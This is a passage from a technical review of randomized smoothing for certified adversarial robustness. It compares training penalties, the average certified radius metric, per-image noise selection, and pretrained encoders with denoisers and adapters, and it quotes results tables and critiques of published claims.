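Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.5 on another. The average is 0.7, and the mean divergence is 0.12. If both copies scored 0.7, the divergence would be zero, but the entropy of the average would still be 0.61. Raising both scores to 0.95 would cut the entropy to 0.20. The divergence term reduces the spread of the scores under noise, and the entropy term makes the average more confident.

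Neither term uses the label, so the penalty is low even when the classifier confidently assigns the same wrong class to every copy of an image. Only the ordinary loss then pushes the prediction towards the correct class.

### Protecting the worst class

A smoothed classifier can have good certified accuracy overall but very low certified accuracy on one class. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to raise the certified accuracy of the worst class. They record the smoothed classifier's errors in a confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class j images that the classifier labels i. The diagonal is zero, so column j adds up to the error rate for class j.

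They argue that the highest of these error rates is at most μ times the matrix's largest eigenvalue, where μ never exceeds the square root of the number of classes. In simulations with random matrices, μ was close to 1. Strictly, they should use the largest singular value instead of the largest eigenvalue. For example, if half of all cats are labeled "dog" and there are no other errors, the error rate for cats is 50%, but the largest eigenvalue is 0 and the largest singular value is 0.5. The training algorithm uses singular vectors, so this gap in the theory doesn't affect the method.

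In each round of training, Jin and colleagues compute the confusion matrix from 100 noise samples and find how fast the singular value grows as each entry increases. They then add an extra loss for each image, weighted by the growth rate for that image's entry.

### Results at matched settings

Jin and colleagues trained existing networks with the penalty for another ten epochs. They also compared noise training with Salman and colleagues' adversarial training, using a ResNet-110, 100,000 samples and the same 500 CIFAR-10 images throughout. Each cell gives certified accuracy over all classes, then for the worst class.

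| σ | Radius | Noise training | Noise training, then eigenvalue penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 68.0% / 42% | 69.2% / 48% | 69.4% / 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0% / 32% | 60.0% / 42% | 63.4% / 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8% / 20% | 43.8% / 24% | 50.0% / 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 59.4% / 36% | 59.8% / 42% | 59.6% / 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 54.6% / 26% | 54.6% / 34% | 54.0% / 24% |
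| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41.4% / 14% | 41.2% / 20% | 45.4% / 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4% / 2% | 23.6% / 4% | 31.0% / 2% |

The benefit of adversarial training grows with the radius. At σ = 0.5, it makes almost no difference to certified accuracy up to radius 0.25, but it adds 4.0 points at radius 0.5 and 7.6 points at radius 1.0. Adversarial training thus seems to enlarge the radii of images that the network already classified well, while adding few correctly classified images. At σ = 0.5, it also lowers certified accuracy on the worst class from 36% to 26% at radius 0.12.

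The eigenvalue penalty does roughly the opposite, barely changing overall accuracy but raising accuracy on the worst class in every row. The evidence is weak because each class has only 50 test images, so a 6-point gain is only three images and the standard error is about 7 points. Every row also uses the same images, so the rows aren't independent evidence. Four other fairness methods, trained from the same starting networks, mostly raised accuracy on the worst class too, though usually by less. Any further training that favours weak classes might therefore produce some of the gain.

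### What the average certified radius rewards

Zhai and colleagues, Jeong and Shin, and many later researchers judged their methods by the ACR. Sun and colleagues, who criticized the metric, surveyed 13 conference papers on smoothing. Ten of the papers modified the base model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on the ACR alone and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

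A constant classifier shows how misleading this can be. If the base model always returns "cat" on a test set with ten equally common classes, all 100,000 noisy copies of every image agree, so at σ = 1 each image receives the maximum radius of 3.81. Only the cat images count toward the ACR, and they are a tenth of the test set, so the ACR is 0.38.

The ResNet-110 that Cohen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 has an area under its certified accuracy curve of about 0.43 up to radius 1.5, and slightly more in total. The constant classifier's ACR is close to that. With 24 million samples, the constant classifier's maximum radius would rise to 5 and its ACR to 0.50, although the classifier itself would be no better.

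The number of samples can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers at σ = 1, a constant classifier on two equally common classes and one that has p_A = 0.9 on every input.

| Samples | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 samples the constant classifier always has the higher ACR, even though it gets half of the inputs wrong.

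The bias comes from the radius formula, whose slope with respect to p_A is 2.5σ just above p_A = 0.5 and exceeds 1,000σ once p_A passes about 0.9997. A given increase in p_A therefore raises the ACR most on images that the network already classifies almost perfectly.

### How the bias affects training

Sun and colleagues found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, the leading methods gave more images a p_A near 1 than noise training did, but also gave more images a p_A near 0. Noise training had the highest share of images with p_A above one half.

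They also measured how strongly each image influences the network's weights, using the length of its gradient. At σ = 0.5, the average gradient length of easy images (those with p_A above one half) was 0.45 times that of hard ones under noise training, which had an ACR of 0.56. The ratio was 0.78 with the consistency penalty (ACR 0.72), 1.00 with adversarial training (ACR 0.68), and 4.28 with the method that had the highest ACR, 0.76. A higher ratio didn't always come with a higher ACR, but every method with a higher ACR than noise training gave easy images relatively more influence than noise training did.

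Sun and colleagues tested a version of noise training that deliberately favours easy images. They discarded hard images partway through training and selected difficult noise vectors to push p_A even closer to 1. They also based the sampling weights on the estimated radius, so the easiest images appeared up to about 1.6 times as often as images with the minimum weight. These changes gave the highest ACR reported on CIFAR-10 and a competitive one on ImageNet. A higher ACR is therefore not evidence that a method improves robustness across the data set.

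Most of this criticism does not apply to certified accuracy curves. The constant classifier's curve is flat at 10% up to radius 3.81, while the trained ResNet-110's curve starts at 47% and is still at 14% at radius 1.5. At a fixed noise level σ, certified accuracy at radius r is, apart from sampling error, the share of images whose correct class has a p_A of at least Φ(r/σ). The curve therefore contains the same information as the distribution of p_A above one half. The full distribution, which Sun and colleagues recommend, also shows how far p_A is below one half for the images that fail.

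Certified accuracy curves can also mislead when researchers report the result from the best noise level at each radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report 67% at radius 0, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. These figures come from three classifiers trained at different noise levels, so a user who deploys one of them won't get all three accuracies.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

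A classifier that used a suitable noise level for each image could combine the strengths of several rows. To measure the potential gain, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, took a fixed pretrained classifier and found which of eight noise levels from 0.125 to 1.0 gave the largest certified radius for each CIFAR-10 test image. The best level varied substantially between images.

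Picking the best noise level σ for each test image and reporting the resulting radius would not be valid. The standard proof assumes that σ is the same for the original and altered images, but the selection rule might give a different σ for the altered image.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022) studied proofs that let σ change between the two points. Sun and colleagues report that the result was largely negative, because proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary only very slightly.

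The reason is that high-dimensional noise vectors at a given σ nearly all have about the same length. On a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, that length is close to 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35. At σ = 0.52, the typical length is 28.8, about three standard deviations away. The two distributions of lengths barely overlap, so a worst-case base model can return one class for noise at σ = 0.5 and another for noise at σ = 0.52. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing σ by just 1% shifts the typical length by more than five standard deviations.

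Other researchers kept σ constant within regions around the test images. Their methods store these regions as new images arrive, so a prediction can depend on earlier queries, and the system can't process images in parallel.

### Certifying the choice of noise level

Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ. Their method certifies an image in three steps. It is unrelated to the 2024 method of the same name.

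1. Run a small network on many copies of the image with noise at σ = 1.0. It votes for one of three levels, 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and the usual formula gives a radius R_σ within which the winning level cannot change.
2. Smooth the main classifier at the chosen level, and compute its certified radius R_c.
3. Return the smaller of the two radii.

Any altered image within R_σ of the original gets the same noise level σ, so inside this certified ball the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier and the ordinary certificate applies. Sun and colleagues present a proof based on Lipschitz continuity as the way around the negative result, but this simpler argument is enough to avoid it.

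Each of the two certificates may fail, so each gets half of the permitted risk. This reduces the radius very little. With 100,000 samples, σ = 1.0 and an estimated p_A of 0.99, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

To train the network that chooses σ, Sun and colleagues compute the radius of each training image at all three noise levels and convert the radii into target probabilities with softmax. If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a target of 0.71. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the targets are nearly equal, since a wrong choice would reduce the radius by only 0.1. They also add the consistency penalty of Jeong and Shin to enlarge R_σ.

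### Results with per-image noise

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples. The first four rows use the same pretrained denoiser and classifier. The last two use models adapted to varying noise levels. Multiscale is an earlier method that picks the largest noise level at which it can certify the image.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
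| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Dual smoothing | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Multiscale, adapted | 76.5% | 39.2% | 21.3% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Dual smoothing, adapted | 70.5% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% |

Among the rows with identical networks, a fixed noise level beats dual smoothing at every radius, with σ = 0.5 ahead up to radius 1.5 and σ = 1.0 ahead at radius 2.0. Even after adaptation, dual smoothing does worse than the unadapted σ = 0.5 classifier up to radius 1.25.

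Dual smoothing covers a wider range than any single level. The adapted version has an accuracy of 70.5% at radius 0 and certifies some images at radius 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. But part of that advantage comes from the small number of samples. With 10,000 samples, σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.60, and with 100,000 the limit would be 1.90.

Dual smoothing's certified accuracy is 6.1 percentage points higher than Multiscale's at radius 0.5 and 3.4 points higher at radius 1.0, but 6.0 points lower at radius 0. On ImageNet, the adapted version reached 48.0% at radius 1.0, compared with 52.4% for an unadapted classifier with noise fixed at σ = 0.5. At radius 2.0, it reached 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for an unadapted classifier with noise fixed at σ = 1.0.

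In dual smoothing, the certified radius can shrink because the small network picks a poor noise level, or because it picks a good one with a small R_σ, which limits the final radius. Spacing the noise levels more closely makes both problems worse. Adding a fourth level, 0.75, lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 35.0%.

Restricting the choice of σ to 0.25 and 0.5 worked better. With the unadapted classifier, this version reached a certified accuracy of 78.4% at radius 0, compared with 73.5% for a fixed σ = 0.5. At radius 0.5 it reached 48.4%, compared with 49.5% for the fixed σ, and at radius 1.0 it was 2.7 points lower than the fixed σ. With all three noise levels, certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

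## Experiments with pretrained encoders

Noise training as described so far trains a new network from scratch for each noise level. Reusing a large pretrained encoder could save much of that work. It could also raise p_A, either because its features separate the classes better or because they change less under noise. Most experiments change both properties at once, so identifying which one enlarged the radius takes some care.

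### A CLIP encoder under smoothing

*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) compared smoothed classifiers with and without a pretrained encoder. The encoder was CLIP's vision transformer, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The researchers added a linear head and fine-tuned both parts together on noisy images. They trained the other classifier, a ResNet-18, from scratch, also with noise. Each certificate used 10,000 noise samples.

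The ResNet-18 always used σ = 0.25. For CLIP, Liu and colleagues tried four noise levels up to σ = 1.0 and picked one that gave accuracy similar to or higher than the ResNet-18's. Their published average radii leave out misclassified images. The table includes those images with a radius of zero, so its averages are the published ones multiplied by the accuracy.

| Data set | Training images | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, CLIP | ACR, ResNet-18 | ACR, CLIP |
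|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 5,000 | 61.0% | 61.2% | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 75.4% | 80.6% | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 39.0% | 41.8% | 0.19 | 0.32 |

On STL10, the ACR more than doubled while the accuracy stayed the same. Part of this gain comes from the noise level. The correctly classified images had an average radius of 1.48, but 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.80 at σ = 0.25, so CLIP must have been smoothed with more noise than the ResNet-18. More noise normally lowers accuracy, but CLIP still matched the ResNet-18's.

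The gain was smallest on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-18 has enough training images to do well by itself. Without smoothing, its accuracy on clean images is 95.3%, compared with 97.3% for CLIP. Liu and colleagues suspect that pretrained features help most when labelled images are scarce. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because it also replaces a small convolutional network with a vision transformer.

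On STL10, the pretrained encoder helped only when it was itself trained on noisy images. When the encoder was frozen and only the head was trained on noisy images, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 39.0% and the ACR from 0.91 to 0.32, below the ResNet-18's 0.38. Fine-tuning on clean images only gave an accuracy of 35.8% and an ACR of 0.26. Without smoothing, the frozen encoder classified 98.5% of clean images correctly, more than the fine-tuned one, so clean accuracy was a poor predictor of the certified radius.

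### Removing the noise before the encoder

In 2020, Salman, Sun and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing as a way around this. It puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, write the resulting base model as F(D(x + ε)), where D is the denoiser and F the classifier.

If the denoiser returns an image close to the original, the classifier receives the kind of input it was trained on and returns the correct class more often. This raises p_A without changing the classifier's weights. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and therefore the radius, but the certificate remains valid because it covers the denoiser and classifier together as one black box.

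A denoiser cannot recover details that the noise has destroyed. The denoiser with the smallest squared error returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. At a high noise level, many different images could have produced it, so the average is blurred and may lack the features the classifier needs.

The original method required a separate denoiser for each noise level σ. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues replaced these with a single pretrained diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they have already learned to denoise at every level. Each noisy copy needs only one denoising step.

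The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The first three rows come from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025). Lei, Berner and colleagues ran the experiment in the third row themselves, using a classifier with about 90 million parameters. The last row is Carlini and colleagues' result for a larger classifier, a ViT-L vision transformer, as quoted in *Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024).

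| Base model | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with noise | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Custom denoiser, ordinary classifier | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | not reported |
| Diffusion denoiser, smaller transformer | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ViT-L | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |

The custom denoiser did worse than noise training at every radius. The diffusion denoiser did better than noise training at small radii, but with the smaller transformer this advantage disappeared by radius 1.5. Switching to the larger classifier raised certified accuracy by 10 percentage points at radius 0.5 and 13 at radius 1.0. Much of the published success of diffusion denoising therefore depends on the classifier.

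Denoising is also slow. Lei and colleagues needed 232 seconds per image for 10,000 samples with the diffusion denoiser, and 80 seconds for 100,000 samples with a noise-trained network. DensePure, a more elaborate method, denoises each copy in several steps and takes a majority vote over repeated attempts. With five attempts, it raised certified accuracy from 61.0% to 64.6% at radius 0.5 but lowered it from 41.4% to 38.4% at radius 1.0, and each image took 52 minutes.

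### Adapters and low-rank updates

An alternative to cleaning the input is to change how the encoder responds to noise by training a small number of extra weights on noisy images. Fu and Wang test three standard ways of doing this with a vision transformer. Prompt-tuning adds trainable vectors to the tokens in every layer, adapters insert small trainable layers, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small correction to selected weight matrices.

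LoRA changes a layer's computation from Wx to Wx + BAx, where W is frozen and B and A are thin trainable matrices. At rank 2 and a layer width of 768, B and A together hold 3,072 parameters, compared with 589,824 in W. Adapting two weight matrices in each of the 12 layers of a ViT-B/16 takes about 74,000 trainable parameters, while 86.6 million stay frozen.

Fu and Wang compared prompt-tuned transformers with a convolutional denoiser on noisy images, and the transformers were more accurate at all the noise levels they tried. They also proposed a version for models whose weights are secret, in which a separate network adds a trained pattern to the image before the noise. The usual formula then gives a certified radius around the image with its pattern. Because the pattern depends on the image, converting this to a radius around the original image would require a bound on how fast the pattern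 changes as the image changes.

Deng and colleagues use a related design in which an adapter computes its own feature vector from the noisy image and adds it to the frozen encoder's features. The head then classifies the sum. For vision transformers, the adapter is a rank-4 update that adds fewer than half a million parameters. The table compares their ImageNet results with other published results. DiffSmooth is a diffusion method that adds a second round of noise after denoising, and the denoising autoencoder is an encoder pretrained to reconstruct noisy images.

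| Method | Encoder | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | ViT-L | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser | ViT-L | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DiffSmooth | ViT-L | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| Denoising autoencoder | ViT-L | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Adapter | ViT-B | 71.8% | 53.6% | 45.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
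| Adapter | ViT-L | 75.4% | 65.1% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 23.9% |

Noise training and diffusion denoising give nearly the same results here, because both start from a pretrained ViT-L. The large gap between them in the previous table therefore seems to come mainly from the networks, not from the denoising. The adapter beats both at every radius while training far fewer weights than noise training. It performs about as well as the denoising autoencoder up to radius 1.5 and worse at larger radii. These figures come from separate studies, so small differences mean little.

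The adapters worked only near the noise level they were trained on, so they did not improve the encoder's response to noise in general. On ImageNet, an adapter trained at σ = 0.25 was 75.8% accurate on noisy images at that level, 37.5% at σ = 0.5 and 0.2% at σ = 1.0. Combining three adapters on one frozen encoder gave accuracies of 73.3%, 62.8% and 41.7% at the three levels, each a few points below that of the adapter trained for that level.

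The CIFAR-10 results of Deng and colleagues are much harder to accept. They report a certified accuracy of 92.8% at radius 1.0 with a ViT-B/16, while the other methods in the comparison reach 32% to 38%. One possible cause is the image size, since a ViT-B/16 usually takes 224 by 224 images and a CIFAR-10 image has to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. If they added the noise after enlarging the images, averaging over the 49 copies of each pixel would reduce the noise by a factor of 7, and a radius of 1.0 on the enlarged image would correspond to only 0.14 on the original.

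Enlarging the images would not explain their results with a ResNet-110, which takes CIFAR-10 images at their original size. They report 43.9% certified accuracy at radius 2.25 with this network, more than twice the best earlier result. Fu and Wang also claim over 98% certified accuracy for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, but their abstract gives no radius. Until someone reproduces such results on images of the original size, the ImageNet results are the better evidence for adapters.

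### Matching features along a denoising path

Lei and colleagues train an encoder for smoothing from the start. Their representation consistency model learns to produce the same features for an image at every stage of denoising. It needs no separate denoiser because it classifies each noisy copy in one pass.

Pretraining uses no labels and works as follows.

1. Take a batch of clean images, and draw one noise vector ε for each.
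2. Pick two neighbouring noise levels t and s, with s slightly lower. For each image x, form x + tε and x + sε, two neighbouring points on an approximate denoising path.
3. Compute the features of all these points. Reward a high cosine similarity between the two points from the same image, and penalise similarity between points from different images.

For image i, the loss in the third step is

−ln( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ),

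where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the noisier point of image i and the less noisy point of image j, and τ is a constant set to 0.2. Since every point matches its neighbour, the noisiest copies become linked to the clean image through a chain of small steps.

This objective resembles the Gaussian robustness score, but it also compares each image with other images. It therefore penalises a constant encoder, which has a perfect Gaussian robustness score. In a batch of 4,096 images, a constant encoder has a loss of ln 4,096, or 8.3, while an encoder whose features have a similarity of 0.9 to the matching point and 0 to all the others has a loss of 3.8. Lei and colleagues add a similar loss on altered versions of the clean images, because without it the model tended towards trivial features.

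After pretraining, they fine-tune the encoder and a linear head on labeled data, once for each noise level, using Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty. They had found it difficult to train a vision transformer from scratch with this penalty.

On ImageNet with 10,000 samples, their model with 90 million parameters had higher certified accuracy than the diffusion denoiser with a classifier of the same size. The difference was 1.6 percentage points at radius 0.5, 3.8 at radius 1.0 and 5.8 at radius 2.0. The test covered 500 images, so the difference at radius 0.5 was only eight images. Their model took 6 seconds per image, compared with 232 seconds for the denoiser and classifier.

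A deeper model with 177 million parameters, certified with 100,000 samples in 101 seconds, reached a certified accuracy of 64.0% at radius 0.5, 51.2% at 1.0, 40.0% at 1.5 and 32.6% at 2.0. It was more accurate than the diffusion denoiser with the small classifier at every radius. Its accuracy was lower than the published figures for the diffusion denoiser with a ViT-L up to radius 1.0, and higher from 1.5. It was less accurate than the ViT-L adapter, which uses a larger encoder.

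Only certification takes little compute. Pretraining on ImageNet took 600,000 steps of 4,096 images each, or about 1,900 passes through the data set, and fine-tuning took another 150 passes for each noise level.

A test with frozen features comes closer to isolating the encoder. Lei and colleagues froze the pretrained encoder, trained a linear head on clean ImageNet images only, and then classified noisy ones. Accuracy was 72.7% without noise, 65.5% at σ = 0.25, 55.6% at σ = 0.5 and 44.9% at σ = 1.0. Because the head was trained without noise, the stability must come from the encoder. These figures are the average probability of the correct class under noise, the quantity the certificate depends on. The clean accuracy is well below the 81.4% of the ordinary transformer that Lei and colleagues used behind the diffusion denoiser, so the stable features may carry less detail.

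Adding noise to a standard pretraining method did not work as well. On CIFAR-10, an encoder pretrained with MoCo-v3 on noisy images had much lower certified accuracy at all radii. Matching noisy points directly to the clean image, without the intermediate steps, also gave worse results.

Pretraining over a wide range of noise levels made the model less dependent on the level used for fine-tuning. The 90-million-parameter model, fine-tuned at σ = 0.25, still classified 37.6% of ImageNet images correctly when smoothed at σ = 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 39.2%, from a network fine-tuned at σ = 1.0 and smoothed at σ = 0.5. Using σ = 0.5 for both gave 36.4%. Cohen and colleagues had found that matching the two levels worked best, but the difference between these two results is only 14 images.

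### Three frozen encoders

*Feature-Space Smoothing* measures encoder sensitivity and certified radius on the same three models, CLIP (ViT-L/14), SigLIP 2 (So400m/14) and EVA-CLIP (ViT-B/16). These encoders were trained on images and text, and they stay frozen. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the encoder, and a small network called a mapper adds a correction to the encoder's features.

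Neither addition uses labels. Training mainly maximizes the cosine similarity between the features of a noisy copy and the encoder's original features for the clean image. Additional loss terms train the denoiser to reconstruct the clean image and keep the mapper from changing the overall statistics of the features. The training set has 5,000 ImageNet images from 50 classes. The test set has 2,500 other images from the same classes, with 10,000 noise samples per image.

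The feature radius is the distance within which the smoothed features keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the clean ones. The table gives its average over the test images.

| Encoder | σ = 0.25, encoder alone | σ = 0.25, with additions | σ = 0.5, encoder alone | σ = 0.5, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
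| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

At noise level σ = 0.5, the additions increased the average feature radius about fourfold for CLIP and SigLIP 2 and about fortyfold for EVA-CLIP, whose radius had been almost zero. Doubling σ increased the radius for all three encoders with the additions, but without them it barely increased the radius for SigLIP 2 and reduced it for the other two.

The feature radius is a function of the Gaussian robustness score, so these gains are not a test of whether lower sensitivity enlarges the certified radius. For CLIP at σ = 0.5, an average radius of 0.101 corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.62, and 0.455 corresponds to about 0.89. The additions were trained to raise this cosine. The table does show that the improvement carries over to new images of the same classes and that a small module can achieve it without changing the encoder.

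SigLIP 2 has the largest feature radius and EVA-CLIP the smallest, with and without the additions. The paper concludes that the final robustness depends on the encoder's own robustness to noise. Three encoders are weak evidence for this, because the two rankings would agree one time in six even if they were unrelated. The ranking also follows model size, and the encoders differ in training data and method, so something other than noise sensitivity could explain the ranking.

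### From feature radii to predictions

*Feature-Space Smoothing* tests classification on the same 50 classes, with noise level σ = 0.5. For each encoder, it trains a head based on cosine similarity and certifies the head's predictions from the robustness score. It also counts votes to certify a classifier with the same encoder and additions.

| Encoder | Average feature radius | Largest average the feature score allows | ACR from the score | ACR from votes |
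|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.455 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.514 | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.363 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The vote count is the only column independent of a cosine score, so it is the best test of the link. SigLIP 2 is clearly first, as its feature radius suggests. CLIP and EVA-CLIP tie, although CLIP's feature radius is a quarter larger, and EVA-CLIP is ahead on the certificate from the score. When the heads are trained separately, the smaller encoder can make up for its less stable features if its margins are larger or if the features move in directions that the head ignores.

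The middle column raises a problem with the certificate from the score. A prediction holds until the certified cosine falls to its threshold γ, which is never below 0, so at σ = 0.5 the prediction radius can exceed the feature radius by at most 0.34. All three reported averages are above this limit, probably because the classification test measures the score on the head's output vector, not on the encoder's features. The trained head may have made that vector much more stable than the features. If so, the ACR from the score describes the encoder and head together and is not a consequence of the feature radii.

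Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 73.3% for CLIP, 80.9% for SigLIP 2 and 71.0% for EVA-CLIP by vote count. Choosing among 50 classes is much easier than among 1,000, so these figures are not comparable with other ImageNet results.

One experiment used CLIP throughout and varied the components added to it. The average certified radius (ACR), computed with the score-based certificate, was 0.34 without additions, 0.62 with the mapper, 0.73 with the denoiser and 0.82 with both. Because the encoder stays the same, this is better evidence than comparisons between encoders that steadier outputs under noise enlarge the radius. Vote counts for all four versions would strengthen this evidence.

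The effect of the head is clearest in image–text retrieval on COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, with CLIP or SigLIP 2 and no trained head.

| Noise level | ACR, CLIP | ACR, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.115 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.103 |

At σ = 0.5, CLIP's ACR is 0.82 on ImageNet and 0.035 on COCO, with the same encoder, denoiser and mapper. Many COCO captions are similar to one another, so the best caption often scores only slightly higher than the next, and a small change in the features is enough to change which ranks first. *Feature-Space Smoothing* confirms that the margins are much smaller on COCO. The images may also account for some of the drop, because the denoiser and mapper were trained only on ImageNet photographs. Requiring only that a correct caption stay among the top five raised the averages slightly, to 0.113 and 0.155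 at σ = 0.25.

One COCO result is hard to reconcile with the theory. At σ = 0.25, CLIP certifies 9.3% of images at both radius 0.375 and radius 0.5. The retrieval radius is smaller than the feature radius whenever γ is above 0.5, and almost no ImageNet image had a feature radius of 0.5 at this noise level. Unless COCO features are far more stable than ImageNet features, the COCO images certified at radius 0.5 must have a γ below 0.5. For two captions with a similarity of 0.6, this would require a margin of at least 0.77, which is implausible for captions this similar.

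### Attacks on the protected encoders

The attack tests use perturbations much larger than the certified radii. The attacker knows the denoiser, mapper and encoder, and searches for a perturbation that minimises the cosine similarity between the perturbed and clean features. The table gives the share of images whose similarity stayed above 0.5 at σ = 0.5 under the stronger attack, which adapts its step size.

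| Encoder | Length 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 58.2% | 5.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 45.8% | 2.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 92.2% | 57.2% | 30.2% | 5.0% | 0.2% |

EVA-CLIP fails first, in line with its smaller feature radius. CLIP holds up slightly better than SigLIP 2, although CLIP has a smaller certified radius. The certificates are very conservative, since at length 0.5 they cover only 37.2% of images for CLIP, while the attack succeeded on none.

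Classification accuracy hardly changed under these attacks. For CLIP it was 86.8% at length 0.5 and 86.2% at length 16, where only 0.6% of the feature vectors still had a similarity above 0.5. This is partly because the attacks try to move the features as far as possible in any direction. An attacker who wants a wrong answer would instead reduce the margin, and accuracy could then be much lower.

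Further tests use the smoothed encoders inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two language models that accept images. Smoothing averages only eight noisy copies, and attackers may change every pixel value by up to 16/255. On a 224 by 224 image, such a change can have an l2 length of 24, so no certificate applies. When LLaVA had to name the object in a photograph, the strongest attack cut its accuracy from 92.4% to 3.8%. Smoothing alone restored it to 70.4%, and smoothing with the denoiser and mapper restored it to 87.2%. The attacks ran with their original settings, and an attack designed to average over the noise might lower accuracy further.

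The same experiment included TeCoA, an adversarially trained encoder. Under attack, the cosine similarity between its features and its clean features was 0.63, compared with 0.60 for the smoothed original encoder, but LLaVA's accuracy was 29.0% with TeCoA and 87.2% with the smoothed encoder. *Feature-Space Smoothing* attributes TeCoA's lower accuracy to adversarial training, which shifts the features away from those the language model was trained to use.
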